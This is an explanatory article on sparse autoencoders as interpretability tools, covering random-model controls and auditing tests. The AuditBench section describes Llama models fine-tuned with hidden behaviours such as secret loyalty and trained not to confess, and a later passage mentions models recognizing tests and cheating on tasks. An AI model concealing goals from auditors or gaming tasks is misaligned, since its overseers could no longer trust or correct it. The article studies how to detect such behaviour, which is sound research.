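An SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

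### SAEs trained on random models

Readable features can also come from a model that has learned nothing. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), automatic label scores don't distinguish SAEs trained on a working transformer from SAEs trained on one with random weights.

The activations of a transformer with random weights still depend on the text. Each token starts as its own random list of numbers, and the random layers mix these lists without fully erasing them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so an SAE could learn one direction for "Paris" and another for semicolons. The label "the word Paris" would then predict the Paris feature's activity very well. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, many of the features they got were for single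 tokens.

The finding weakens the common argument that if a label predicts a feature's activity, the feature must reflect something the model has learned. EleutherAI's labels for Llama features did far better than labels for an SAE with random weights, but that control shows only that training the SAE matters. To show that training Llama matters, researchers would need to train an ordinary SAE on a randomly initialized Llama.

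Evidence from interventions is much less affected. Researchers replaced Claude's Texas features with California features and got "Sacramento". That result depended on later layers having learned state capitals, which a random model's layers have not. Stability across seeds, which Gerasimov and colleagues tested on a random GPT-2, can also distinguish trained models from random ones.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

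Steering and detection tests usually start with a known concept, which gives supervised methods an advantage. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour doesn't know what to collect examples of, so features should be more useful there.

Anthropic tested auditing with a game in which researchers fine-tuned a Claude model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs, but also points out a weakness in the game. The players had a dataset that included some of the documents used to teach the model its goal, and those documents were obviously suspicious. Some solutions therefore amounted to searching the data by meaning, which an SAE can help with but so can ordinary search software. In a real audit, the documents might not be available. The game showed that auditors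 can find a hidden goal, but not that they need an SAE to do it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and taught each one with either example conversations or made-up documents describing a model that behaved that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods for each, which gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

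The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool. Some of the success rates were:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
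| Many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the auditor's side had written | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's activations, but they need a second model to write a wide variety of inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques scored no better than ordinary chat.

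The SAE tool used Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50. It ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 strongest features at each token, leaving out tokens where the features had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tool helped little on any type of model. Other tools that read or changed activations did somewhat better. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the five tools of this kind raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.

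The SAE might have done better with different prompts, because a secret loyalty may not activate any unusual features until the conversation turns to politics. The agent also limited the results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced useful evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't pick out the relevant evidence or didn't draw the right conclusion. A stronger agent might get more from the same features. Audits with neurons and with natural language autoencoders have had more encouraging results, but they used different models and rules, so the success rates aren't comparable.

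### DeepMind's change of strategy and the case for discovery

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made SAEs a lower priority before AuditBench came out. Smith and colleagues wrote that their harmful-intent result would not have been enough by itself to justify the change. But other groups had found similar failures in probing, steering and unlearning, and there were few clear cases of SAEs beating a good baseline. They argued that such cases shouldn't be so hard to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

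In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said that it had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity without learning much about whether SAEs were useful. It now tries to start each project with a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that stands in for a problem expected with future ones, and it tries simple methods such as prompting, steering and probes first. The team said it also changed its approach because newer models show behaviours worth studying, such as recognizing tests and cheating on tasks, and because most existing interpretability methods struggle with large models that reason at length and act as agents.

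In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, DeepMind's Nanda says that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but do worse than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want. The features for familiar and unfamiliar names were one unexpected discovery. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature was another, because researchers without an SAE might not have thought to look for a persona in a model trained on insecure code.

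AuditBench is hard to reconcile with this view, since the agent had to discover something unexpected and the SAE hardly helped. The settings differ, because the researchers behind the best-known discoveries chose their prompts carefully and tested promising features with experiments, while the agent got a list of features from general prompts. But people also remember the searches that succeeded, and nobody has counted the ones that found nothing. A fairer test would give equally skilled auditors the same time with and without an SAE.

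Some readers objected to the change of strategy. One reply to DeepMind's post argued that demanding a practical benefit within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from curiosity and have uses nobody can predict. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks that too many already do. It suggests exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a measurable task that would confirm the findings, and trying something else if there isn't one.
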